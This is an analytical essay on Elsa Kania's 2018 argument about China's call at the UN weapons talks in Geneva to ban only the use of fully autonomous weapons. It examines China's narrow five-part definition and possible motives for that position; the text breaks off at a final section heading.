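# Elsa Kania on China's 2018 position on lethal autonomous weapons

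## What China said in Geneva in April 2018, and what Kania wrote about it

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation to a United Nations expert meeting in Geneva called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous ones. Four days later, in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, the analyst Elsa Kania (2018) argued that this commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. She saw a degree of "strategic ambiguity" in China's position, meaning that China kept it unclear enough to leave several later courses of action open.

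Kania is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, where she works on Chinese military strategy and emerging technologies. Her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* described how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was pursuing artificial intelligence for uses ranging from swarms of cooperating drones to electronic warfare and software that helps commanders make decisions. She therefore approached the Geneva talks from her research on the weapons programmes, and most of her article compares what Chinese diplomats said with what the Chinese military was thinking and doing.

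### The treaty and its Group of Experts

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. China has joined all five protocols, as it noted in a later paper (China, 2025), including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's full title, given in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), begins with "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of" certain weapons. A ban that covers only use is therefore less unusual under the CCW than it would be under the separate convention on anti-personnel mines, whose parties also gave up producing and stockpiling them.

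CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a new protocol. Even so, the Congressional Research Service (2021) expected the United States, Russia and China to have particular influence over the talks, because they are the leading military powers.

In 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the Group of Experts), which first met in November 2017. Wareham (2018) explained in *Report on Activities* that any interested state could take part, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups that wants a ban, and her account of the April session is among the fullest. Delegates from 84 countries attended the session, which ran from 9 to 13 April. They discussed how to characterise the weapons, what part humans should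 play in using them, and which legal or political responses were possible. They took no formal decisions and were not negotiating a treaty. The CCW's members would decide the Group's next mandate at their annual meeting that November.

The states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons either. In November 2017 a Chinese delegate had remarked that some people in the room were discussing unicorns while others were discussing zebras and donkeys. Pytlak (2018) recalled the remark in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, an editorial in a newsletter for the delegates, and found that the states were no closer to a definition in April. A few states held that autonomous weapons did not exist. The meaning of a government's call to ban "fully autonomous" weapons therefore depends a good deal on how that government defines the phrase.

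### The paper of December 2016

China had put its views in writing sixteen months earlier, in China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). Kania mistakenly attributes this paper to a December 2016 session of the Group of Experts. AGORA, an online database of AI policy documents, lists it under the Fifth Review Conference, a general meeting of the CCW's members, and dates it 12 December 2016. The Group of Experts did not hold its first session until eleven months later. The error does not affect Kania's argument, but the two papers she compares went to different bodies, the 2016 paper to a conference of the treaty's members and the 2018 paper to a working group still arguing over terms.

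In the 2016 paper, China treated defining the weapons as a precondition for everything else. It wanted a strict account of the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague, although campaigners favoured the second phrase. On international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, China doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians and held that it could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for the weapon's use. States already review the legality of their own new weapons, but China argued that these reviews vary from country to country and bind nobody. It therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, "similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons", the CCW protocol that forbids the use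 of lasers designed to blind.

This is a real commitment to new law, and China gave reasons for it, but it is narrower than a summary may suggest. The proposed protocol concerned "issues related to the use" of the weapons, so China's position was already limited to use well before 2018. China did not use the word "ban", though the laser comparison pointed towards one. It acknowledged that the weapons had a military purpose in places under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, but warned in the same paragraph that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. As a next step, it asked only for more expert meetings.

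Campaigners do not seem to have read China's December 2016 paper as a call for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) records when each state declared its support for one. Five Latin American states (Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela) joined the list on 12 and 13 December 2016, just when China submitted its paper, but China did not join until April 2018. The Campaign had strong reason to count such a large military power as a supporter, so China's absence from the list in 2016 is fairly good evidence of how people read the paper.

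China took a further position between the two papers, at the Group's first session. Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that China held that states should prohibit weapons that cannot meet the requirements of humanitarian law. This conditional position leaves open which autonomous weapons, if any, would fail to meet those requirements.

### April 2018: a paper, then a statement

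The chair of the April 2018 session, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, invited states to send working papers in advance. China sent one titled "Position Paper" (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7). Kania compared it with China's previous paper and found that it no longer included support for a binding protocol. Instead, China asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" to the weapons. A government could make that request while opposing any new law, because it concerns how existing law applies.

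China kept much of its humanitarian language. In the passages that Kania quotes, it again raised the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians and urged countries to take precautions and avoid indiscriminate use against civilians. But it dropped the legal remedy it had attached to these concerns in 2016. China now listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started, and Kania judged the resulting definition very narrow. In another sentence she quotes, China insisted that there be no preset premises or prejudged outcome that might hold back AI technology.

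Anyone who read only this paper would have concluded that China was backing away from new law, but the delegation said something different on the last day of the session.

The Group of Governmental Experts discussed possible legal and political responses on Friday 13 April. Kania writes that the Chinese delegation expressed its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), China made this call that morning, its first of this kind. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists China as speaking third that day, after Argentina and Germany, and again towards the end.

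The Campaign then asked the delegation how far the ban would reach. The delegation answered that it would be "limited to use only", and Wareham later explained that it would therefore not cover the development or production of the weapons. China's call had already specified "use", but a listener could have taken this for diplomatic habit, since the word also appears in the treaty's title. The reply ruled out that reading. By its own account, China wanted a rule against using fully autonomous weapons but not against making them.

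Summaries of "China's 2018 position" often combine the paper and the statement. An online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes a journal article that sets out the five characteristics and adds that China continued to endorse a binding instrument in 2018. Both points are true, but the characteristics come from a paper that contains no support for new law, and the endorsement comes from a speech a few days later. Presenting them together suggests a single consistent document and hides the inconsistency that Kania found interesting.

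Kania's own argument relies on an inference. She takes the ban China called for on Friday to cover the weapons China had defined in its paper earlier that month, which would be very few. Neither she nor the Campaign reports that the delegation repeated the definition when it called for the ban. The inference is still reasonable, because the same delegation had submitted the paper for the same session, and in 2016 it had offered no definition that could serve as an alternative. But China could later deny the connection, which is part of what makes its position ambiguous.

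Kania opens her article by reporting that the Chinese air force, also on 13 April, released details of a coming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new concepts for swarm combat. She writes that the coincidence "illustrates" the gap between China's diplomacy and its weapons development, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. She mentions no armed drones and no link between the air force's timing and the delegation's. The contest also did not conflict with what China had said in Geneva, because a ban only on use would still allow contests, prototypes and even finished weapons. The announcement does show that the air force was openly working towards autonomous swarms, with combat in mind, while the diplomats spoke.

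Kania's headline claim is easy to defend in one respect. If China asked only for a ban on use, the ban could not be expected to stop China from building the weapons, even if every state signed and obeyed it. Her article is more contestable on the definition, which she thinks could make the ban merely symbolic while quietly legitimising other autonomous weapons, and on why China might have wanted that outcome.

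### Where other states stood

China's call put it on the Campaign's list of states in favour of a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 during the session. Austria joined on the Monday, and China, Colombia and Djibouti on the Friday. The others were mostly from Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, along with Pakistan and the Holy See. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

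The figure of 26, which Kania repeats, comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an advocacy group, and rests on its reading of national statements. The Campaign marked China with an asterisk and noted that its call concerned use. The Campaign also wanted a ban on developing and producing the weapons, and by that standard the count was 25.

France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law on the subject. Kania describes them as rejecting proposals for a ban. Wareham's description is broader, because refusing any negotiation also excludes one that might have led to milder rules. About two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need for new law at that time. On 21 May, the Campaign revised its figures to at least 32 states in favour of a new treaty or protocol and roughly a dozen against, with Germany,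 Australia and South Korea now among the opponents.

Pytlak (2018) wrote of human control in *Choices*, her editorial at the close of the session, that "no state supports a weapon that operates entirely without it". States differed over how much control was enough and whether to require it by law. China had committed itself to very little on how much control was enough, because no government at the meeting was defending the kind of weapon it had asked to outlaw, but it had broken with the other major military powers on whether to make law. Under the consensus rule, however, any one of the five objectors could block the protocol China had asked for.

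## Which weapons China's definition covers and which it leaves out

China's April 2018 paper said lethal autonomous weapons have five characteristics. Kania quotes China's explanations of the last four. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode, 2023), the journal article that *China’s position on autonomous weapons* excerpts, gives a fuller wording of the first.

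1. Lethality: "sufficient payload (charge) for it to be lethal".
2. Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination (China wrote "impossibility for termination"): "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. Indiscriminate effect: the device will "execute the task of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
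5. Evolution: "through interaction with the environment the device can learn autonomously", and it can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

### All five, or only some?

The scope of China's definition depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics or only some of them. If it must have all five, a weapon that lacks even one falls outside the definition. If any one were enough, the definition would cover every rifle, because rifles are lethal, and every artillery shell, because nobody can call one back. That would be absurdly broad, so China cannot have meant it. On a middle reading, lethality and autonomy define the class, and the other three characteristics describe dangers typical of it. The definition would then be fairly broad.

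The 2018 wording does not settle which reading is correct, because China lists the five characteristics without a rule for combining them, at least in the passages reproduced by Kania and by Qiao-Franco and Bode. The setting somewhat supports the middle reading, since the delegates were discussing how to characterise the weapons and had not begun to draft a legal test. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States had recommended identifying characteristics rather than negotiating a definition. The *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), the official account of the April session, describes one approach as collecting characteristics on a master list first and judging their relevance to the treaty afterwards. China could therefore say that it had contributed to such a list and had never proposed a test.

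Still, the better reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition. China worded most of them as properties of "the device" rather than as risks that might accompany it. Kania also reads the list this way, treating a weapon that lacks any one characteristic as outside the definition, and Qiao-Franco and Bode call the five "essential features". China's later *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) suggested prohibiting systems "with all of the five characteristics". This doesn't prove what the drafters meant in 2018, but nothing suggests that they had changed their minds in between.

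### Five weapons, tested

The cases in this table are the author's illustrations and come neither from China's paper nor from Kania. All the weapons carry explosives.

| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility of termination | Indiscriminate effect | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets but that an operator can recall | Yes | Doubtful: nobody approves the target, but recall is a form of control | No | No, if it seeks one type of target | No |
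| Drone swarm under a human supervisor | Yes | No | No, while the supervisor can call it off | Depends on how well it recognises targets | Only if it learns in the field |
| Drone that attacks after losing its radio link | Yes | Doubtful: an operator controlled it for part of the flight | Doubtful: no before the link fails, yes afterwards | Depends on how well it recognises targets | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes in practice, though a deminer can clear it | Yes | No |
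| Learning weapon with a shutdown switch | Yes | Doubtful: the switch is a form of control | No | Depends on how well it recognises targets | Yes |

None of these weapons meets all five conditions. The mine comes closest, although it is the oldest and simplest device in the table. It operates without human control and explodes under soldiers and children alike, and it falls outside the definition only because it cannot learn. A definition of autonomous weapons needs some way to exclude simple automatic devices. According to *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Norway did this differently in 2017, by excluding highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time. China's learning requirement excludes far more, because even a very sophisticated weapon fails it if the software stays fixed after the weapon leaves the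 factory.

The Israeli Harpy is a real example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to a document in the National Security Archive at George Washington University, its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, some analysts count it as a lethal autonomous weapon, and Israel has exported it to China and other countries. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, so it attacks a particular kind of object, and it does not learn. It would therefore lack two of the five characteristics in China's definition even if nobody could recall it in flight.

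The swarm falls outside the class that China described in Geneva because a human supervises it. In a submission to the United Nations, the United States says its military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so the same swarm is an autonomous weapon under American military policy.

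Whether the drone that loses its radio link is autonomous in China's sense depends on the words "entire process" and "task", and China did not say where a task begins. If the task begins at launch, the operator has already intervened and the drone is not autonomous. If a new task begins when the link fails, nobody controls any part of that task, and nobody can stop the drone either. On a strict enough reading, even the order to launch would count as human intervention, so no weapon that a soldier launches could qualify. The delegates knew of the problem, and according to the chair's summary, some argued in April that links between a weapon and its chain of command must continue, even if only intermittently.

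The delegates also discussed whether weapons with a manual override or a self-destruct function fell within the Group's mandate. The chair recorded a feeling that the Group could leave the "stop button" for later, along with lethality and self-learning. China's list already excluded weapons with a working stop button, but China set no standard for what counted as one. A person with two seconds to halt several hundred drones would technically have a way to terminate them, but would have hardly any chance of doing so in practice.

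Of the five characteristics, lethality excludes the fewest weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that even a household hammer can be lethal, and proposes asking whether a weapon's makers designed it to be lethal. China's reference to a sufficient payload also concerns how the weapon is built, and almost anything that carries explosives meets it. Impossibility of termination excludes more weapons, but China was not alone in using it. The Netherlands' 2017 definition, also in the *Comparative Analysis*, covers weapons that select and engage targets matching set criteria, in attacks that no human can stop after launch. A radar-hunting missile that cannot be recalled could meet that definition.

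That missile falls outside China's definition because China also required indiscriminate effect and evolution. These two requirements account for most of the exclusions. The first is the stranger one because, on a literal reading, a weapon that kills "regardless of" its targets would also kill the troops of the army that launched it, and few commanders would order such a weapon.

### Kania's argument, step by step

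Kania states her objection in a few sentences. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. China counts a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it has all five characteristics.
2. A weapon with even limited human involvement lacks autonomy in China's sense. One that can tell legitimate from illegitimate targets lacks indiscriminate effect, and one with a failsafe that allows a shutdown lacks impossibility of termination.
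3. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so defined, would therefore leave all these weapons alone.
4. When states outlaw the worst weapons of some kind, they imply that the remaining ones are acceptable.
5. So the ban could be a symbol while it implicitly legitimised semi-autonomous weapons and even some fully autonomous ones.

Kania leaves the first and fourth steps of the argument unstated. The first is probably right, for the reasons given above. She is more cautious than she needs to be in the second. Her example is a weapon that has limited human involvement and can also distinguish between targets, but if the definition covers only weapons with all five characteristics, either feature would be enough to exclude it. The third step then follows.

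The fourth step is the doubtful one. It is legally false, because a weapon outside the ban would remain subject to international humanitarian law. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also reads China's criteria as cumulative, and points out that weapons outside them could still be unlawful if they fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to weigh civilian harm. The step is more plausible politically. A government that wanted to buy a supervised swarm could tell its critics that the world had already dealt with killer robots, and negotiators who had spent years reaching consensus on one protocol might have little desire to negotiate another. Kania writes only that the ban "could" have this effect, which seems fair.

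A related objection, which Kania does not develop, is that the ban would partly duplicate existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, expressly so in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party. If the ban covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, using one anywhere near civilians would be unlawful even without a new protocol. Even opponents of new law could accept most of this. In November 2017 France said that it could not consider deploying autonomous weapons without proof that they could comply with humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks.

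The ban would still add a little to existing law. It would apply even where there are no civilians to hit, such as in attacks on warships far out at sea, where an indiscriminate weapon may otherwise be lawful. It might also apply on the contaminated battlefields where China, in 2016, saw a military use for autonomous weapons. Banning the weapon by name would stigmatize it and spare lawyers from arguing each attack on its facts. But armies have little reason to want such a weapon.

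### The PLA's own definition

Kania contrasts the diplomats' list with an entry in the PLA's official dictionary of military terms. In 2011 the dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically" (translation given in Kania 2020). Such a weapon often includes systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions. The entry does not require that humans be absent or unable to intervene, or that the weapon learn.

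This definition nearly reverses the results in the table. The swarm and the learning weapon qualify if they use AI to find and attack enemy targets, regardless of who supervises them or what switches they have. The drone that has lost its link also qualifies if AI guides its attack. The loitering munition qualifies unless its seeker is too simple for anyone to call AI. Only the mine, which came closest to meeting the diplomats' definition, is clearly excluded, because it neither pursues targets nor distinguishes between them.

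Kania rightly calls the diplomatic definition "much more stringent" than the military one, but this understates the difference. The PLA's military definition describes a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets, while the April 2018 paper describes one that kills regardless of target. If "distinguish" means telling an enemy from a civilian, no weapon can fit both definitions. If it means only picking out a target from its surroundings, a little overlap is possible. A ban based on the paper's five characteristics would exclude nearly every weapon that fits the military definition from its scope.

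A military dictionary describes what an army uses or hopes to use, and a proposal for a ban describes what states should give up, so their definitions ought to differ. The difference does not show that anyone was being deceitful. Kania cautions that the dictionary entry was seven years old and that Chinese military thinking had moved on. She concludes only that there may be "daylight" between the diplomats and the armed forces. In her 2020 paper she adds that Chinese strategists and scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than about "autonomous weapons". A Chinese officer could therefore work on "AI weapons" without thinking of them as the subject of the talks in Geneva.

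### A ban on use only

China's proposed ban covered use but not development or production. Whether this limit was evasive depends on which treaties one compares it with.

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China had named as its model in 2016, forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not forbid developing, producing or stockpiling them. The much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. An international organisation inspects their facilities.

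China's decision to limit its ban to use was ordinary by the CCW's standards. The treaty's protocol on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays prohibits only their use, and its protocol on incendiary weapons restricts only how states may use them. No CCW protocol bans the development or production of a weapon. The delegation also answered plainly when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about the limit, which suggests it was not being evasive. Yet a ban on use alone, taken literally, is narrower than the laser protocol, because it would allow a state to sell the weapons. The Campaign's reports do not mention transfers, so the delegation may not have considered them.

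The laser protocol is also relevant to Kania's worry about legitimation. It exempts blinding that occurs as a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment, but requires states to take precautions against permanently blinding people when using lasers. A narrow ban can thus explicitly accept similar weapons while still placing duties on those who use them.

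The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an older example of a use-only ban. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and several built up large stockpiles. Governments did not agree on the wider chemical ban until 1993, almost seventy years later. Someone who favours China's proposal can point out that the broad ban followed the narrow one, while a sceptic can point to the long delay.

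A ban on developing autonomous weapons would be difficult to draft and to check, because much of what makes them autonomous is software, often close to civilian software. This also makes a ban on use difficult to enforce, since the same drone might fly under supervision one day and without it the next, and an investigator would need the attacker's own records to tell whether it had been supervised. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the CCW talks exclude existing weapons, so the members regard any ban as pre-emptive, although in April 2018 some delegations held that such weapons already existed. A pre-emptive ban that permits development loses much of the advantage of acting early, because armies could build the weapons and come to rely on them before the rule was tested in war.

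How much it matters that China would ban only the use of these weapons, and not their development, depends on the definition. The distinction would matter a great deal under the American definition, which covers weapons that armies want, but little under China's five characteristics, because hardly anyone has a reason to develop an unstoppable weapon that attacks regardless of its targets. China's definition is therefore a bigger obstacle to an effective ban than the limit to use.

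### The delegates' reply

Qiao-Franco and Bode combine research on international norms with practice theory, which traces norms to what people routinely do in their work. They examined what Chinese actors do in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, and concluded that these competing practices pull China's position in different directions. They also interviewed Chinese delegates to the Group of Experts about the criticism that China's definition is too narrow. Their own view is that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation.

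The delegates disagreed that the definition was narrow, because rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

Interviews are better for learning how officials understand their own text than for learning whether they are candid about it. Even if the delegates were sincere, their reply covers only one of the five characteristics. If an American company built a drone that operated with no human oversight, attacked only tanks and ran software that never changed in the field, China's ban would not cover it, because the drone would lack indiscriminate effect and evolution. The delegates were defending a definition made up of lethality and autonomy, which is broader than the one their government had submitted. Technical progress may well bring weapons that learn and need no supervision, but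 it gives armies no reason to build weapons that can't be shut off or that strike indiscriminately.

The reply makes more sense if the delegates had an accident in mind. China's paper referred to indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control", and a weapon that has learned beyond its makers' expectations and no longer responds to commands fits the five characteristics quite well. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science have expressed a similar fear, warning of a superintelligence that could "evolve itself" and end up controlling society, according to *The PRC considers military AI ethics*. But a ban on use would hardly cover such an accident, because the weapon could still be switched off when its commander launched it and so would not yet have met the definition.

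## Kania's explanations of why China took this position

The Chinese military was as interested in AI as the American and Russian militaries were, but of the three countries, only China publicly supported a ban. Kania considers four explanations. China may have wanted to keep its options open, to practise what the PLA calls legal warfare, or to put pressure on democracies. Or its diplomats and soldiers may have held different views. Kania presents all four tentatively, writing that China "might be" strategically ambiguous and that its objective "may be" to exert pressure. The paper therefore does not establish that China was waging legal warfare in Geneva.

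### What strategic ambiguity is, and what it is not

Kania pairs "strategic ambiguity" with an "apparent preference for optionality", so she means the vagueness is deliberate. After 13 April, China could press for a protocol, let the matter drop, or build almost any autonomous weapon its army wanted without contradicting anything it had said.

The same record could also come from a government that is deceptive, undecided or divided. A deceptive government has secretly decided to use the weapons it says it wants to outlaw. An undecided government is unclear because it does not yet know what it wants. In a divided government, the foreign ministry and the armed forces each have a clear view, but their combined statements look vague from outside.

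Each explanation would need different evidence. A delegation trying to deceive should give false or evasive answers, but China's told campaigners plainly that its ban would not cover development, which is evidence against deception. An undecided government should become clearer as it studies the subject, while a deliberately vague one should stay vague despite years of requests for clarification. To show that Chinese officials were divided, it would help to know who drafted the April 2018 paper and whether PLA officers approved it. The best evidence of deliberate ambiguity would be the delegation's instructions from Beijing, which are not public. Kania was working from two position papers, an oral statement and her knowledge of the PLA. These are enough to show that China's position was ambiguous, but not that China meant it to be.

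### Keeping options open

Kania mainly suggests that ambiguity gave China more freedom to develop autonomous weapons while it kept a "rhetorical commitment to the position of those seeking a ban". Her evidence is that the April 2018 paper combined humanitarian concern with a narrow definition of these weapons.

China's position aligned it with governments as well as campaigners. Wareham records that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument, and that a group of African states wanted one "at the earliest". China could side with these governments without accepting the ban that campaigners wanted. On the day China spoke, Wareham's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) called for a prohibition on all weapons that lack an acceptable level of human control, which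 would cover far more weapons than China's five characteristics would.

A wish to keep its options open explains China's April 2018 paper better than its call for a ban a few days later. The paper committed China to nothing, and the delegation would have kept more flexibility by saying nothing further. The United States and Russia kept all their freedom by refusing new law. To explain the call for a ban as well, we have to suppose that China valued its standing among the ban's supporters and thought the call would restrict it little.

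Evans (2018), in *Too Early for a Ban*, reports that at the Group of Experts' first session, in November 2017, the United States had already declined to support negotiations on any political or legally binding document. Since the CCW works by consensus, China could reasonably expect that its protocol would not be adopted.

### Legal warfare

Kania writes that the PLA has traditionally sought "to exploit rather than be constrained by legal frameworks". *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*, her 2016 article in China Brief, explains the origins of two Chinese phrases she uses for this approach. The three warfares are public opinion, psychological and legal warfare, which the PLA made part of its political work in 2003.

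"Legal principle superiority" means having the stronger legal case. The term comes from the 2015 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. The textbook calls on officers to use domestic law, international law and the laws of war to gain that advantage and make the adversary's conduct look illegitimate. It also tells them to respect the basic principles of law, but it makes the protection of national interests the highest standard.

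A 2014 textbook from the same university lists "restriction through law" as one of seven functions of the three warfares. Cheng (2012), in *Winning Without Fighting*, a Heritage Foundation report that Kania cites in her 2016 article, gives a better idea of what it might involve. He quotes a PLA author on "using the law to constrain the enemy" and imagines lawyers filing motions in American courts to delay a military intervention, or using Japan's pacifist constitution to challenge its support for American forces.

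Applied to the Geneva talks, the idea would imply that a treaty on autonomous weapons would constrain armies that take law seriously and leave the PLA freer. Even if no treaty followed, China would look like the more law-abiding power. Cheng already distrusted treaties for such reasons. He advised the United States to stay out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because China might use its rules against the American navy without feeling bound by them.

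Yet Cheng also gives a reason to doubt that China's position was legal warfare. He writes that legal warfare happens only in the context of actual warfare, and that legal disputes "in a non-military context are not legal warfare". He adds that it starts before hostilities and probably includes attempts to shape international law, which makes the limit less clear, but a disarmament meeting with no particular conflict in view is at best a borderline case. Kania also does not connect the Geneva delegation with the PLA's political department, which is responsible for the three warfares. In 2016 she had cautioned that the textbooks are theoretical works and not official statements of strategy.

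A more damaging objection is that "restriction through law" fits the April position badly. A rule restricts an adversary only if it covers something the adversary has or wants, and China's definition covers almost nothing in anyone's arsenal. A government that wanted to restrict the United States would have done better to adopt the Pentagon's own broad definition.

"Legal principle superiority" fits better, but most governments want to look law-abiding in a negotiation. According to Cheng, PLA analysts regard the United States as a leading practitioner of legal warfare, partly because it obtained UN authorisation before the 1991 Gulf War. If obtaining authorisation counts as legal warfare, the concept is too broad to help much in explaining China's motives in Geneva. It would have fitted the opposite policy just as well, since an observer could have described a refusal to negotiate as an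 attempt to escape legal constraint.

### Pressure on democracies

Kania thinks it "worth considering" whether China hoped to put pressure on the United States and other countries whose militaries have to take public opinion into account. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' activities illustrate this difference between political systems. Wareham recounts that in the weeks before the April session, the Campaign wrote to South Korea's foreign minister about a military AI centre at KAIST, a leading university. It also wrote to Google about Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse surveillance video with AI, and to the French defence minister about France's policy. After AI experts called for a boycott of KAIST, its president said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. Wareham lists no comparable approach to a Chinese ministry, company or university in those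 weeks.

Campaigners were thus already pressing democracies, and China's support could only help them. This shows that China stood to gain from the pressure, but not that it acted for that reason. The definition is again a problem, because a ban that Washington could have signed without giving anything up was an odd way to embarrass it.

The public sees headlines and not definitions, so the headline "China backs ban, America refuses" could plausibly have been useful to China whatever the details of its position. If that was the plan, though, Chinese officials or state media should have drawn attention to the contrast after 13 April, and Kania, writing four days later, gave no examples of them doing so.

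### Diplomats and soldiers

Kania's remaining explanation is that there may be "daylight" between China's diplomats and its armed forces, in which case the position need not have been planned. The PLA may not even have had a settled view for the diplomats to depart from. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) had noted that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy and that its technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. The competing practices that Qiao-Franco and Bode later described support her suggestion.

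However, the definition suits the PLA remarkably well. It covers practically none of the PLA's projects, whereas diplomats who ignored the military would probably have drafted one that covered at least a few. This suggests that somebody was looking after the PLA's interests, whether or not an officer took part in the drafting. The Communist Party also has authority over both the ministry and the PLA and could have settled a serious dispute between them.

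Division and strategic ambiguity are compatible explanations, since officials who disagree often settle on vague wording, which their leaders may then find convenient and keep. This combination is more plausible than any of Kania's four explanations alone, but no public information in April 2018 could confirm it.

### Two precedents

Kania finds some reason for hope in China's record elsewhere. She cites the political scientist Iain Johnston, whose research showed that China after Mao was willing in some cases to accept "self-constraining commitments to arms control and disarmament treaties". A Chinese call for a treaty could therefore be sincere.

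In 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of the process. China was also denouncing American "cyber hegemonism" and calling for cooperation in cyberspace while the PLA's new Strategic Support Force developed offensive cyber capabilities. Kania asks whether China would use the talks on autonomous weapons in the same way, condemning American efforts without restraining its own.

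Neither precedent does much to explain China's position. Johnston's finding is about commitments that constrained China, and a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would hardly have constrained it. China helped block an agreed text in the information security group, but in Geneva it asked for one and others blocked it. The closer parallel is that China used cooperative language while continuing military development, though a ban on use alone would permit that development.

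### Why the PLA may not want uncontrollable weapons

Despite these suspicions, Kania argues that the PLA was unlikely to "unleash fully autonomous 'killer robots' on the battlefield". One of her reasons is that AI in 2018 was too new and too brittle (liable to fail in unfamiliar conditions) for such weapons to be an advantage. That reason was bound to weaken as the technology improved.

Her other explanation concerns the PLA as an institution and is likely to hold for longer. The PLA favours centralised control, and its commanders don't trust subordinates enough to give them much freedom, "let alone machines". It is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, with a duty to keep the Party in power, so an unpredictable weapon is a political risk as well as a military one. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

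In *Battlefield Singularity*, however, Kania wrote that the PLA might be less averse than the United States to taking humans "out of the loop" if that brought an advantage. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, she reports that some PLA thinkers expect people to move from "in the loop", where they approve each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise, and eventually outside it. Others, such as Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, warn that AI's speed and potential for error could create acute risks.

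These views are fairly easy to reconcile, because a military can take people out of individual decisions without giving up control of the weapon. Senior commanders who distrust their junior officers might even welcome a machine that attacks on its own within strict orders and stops when told to, but not one that cannot be controlled. On the argument from command culture, the PLA therefore has a reason to avoid weapons that nobody can stop, but much less reason to avoid autonomous weapons in general.

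China would therefore give up little under its proposed ban, which would forbid roughly what the PLA had its own reasons to avoid. This also makes the proposal easier to believe, since a government can sincerely want to outlaw a weapon it does not want, especially if it fears that a rival might build one, as the Chinese delegates said they did. But China's support for the ban is weak evidence of how much restraint it would accept on weapons it did want. Kania also notes that taking part in the talks fitted China's 2017 AI plan, which called for deeper international cooperation on AI laws.

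### The United States and Russia

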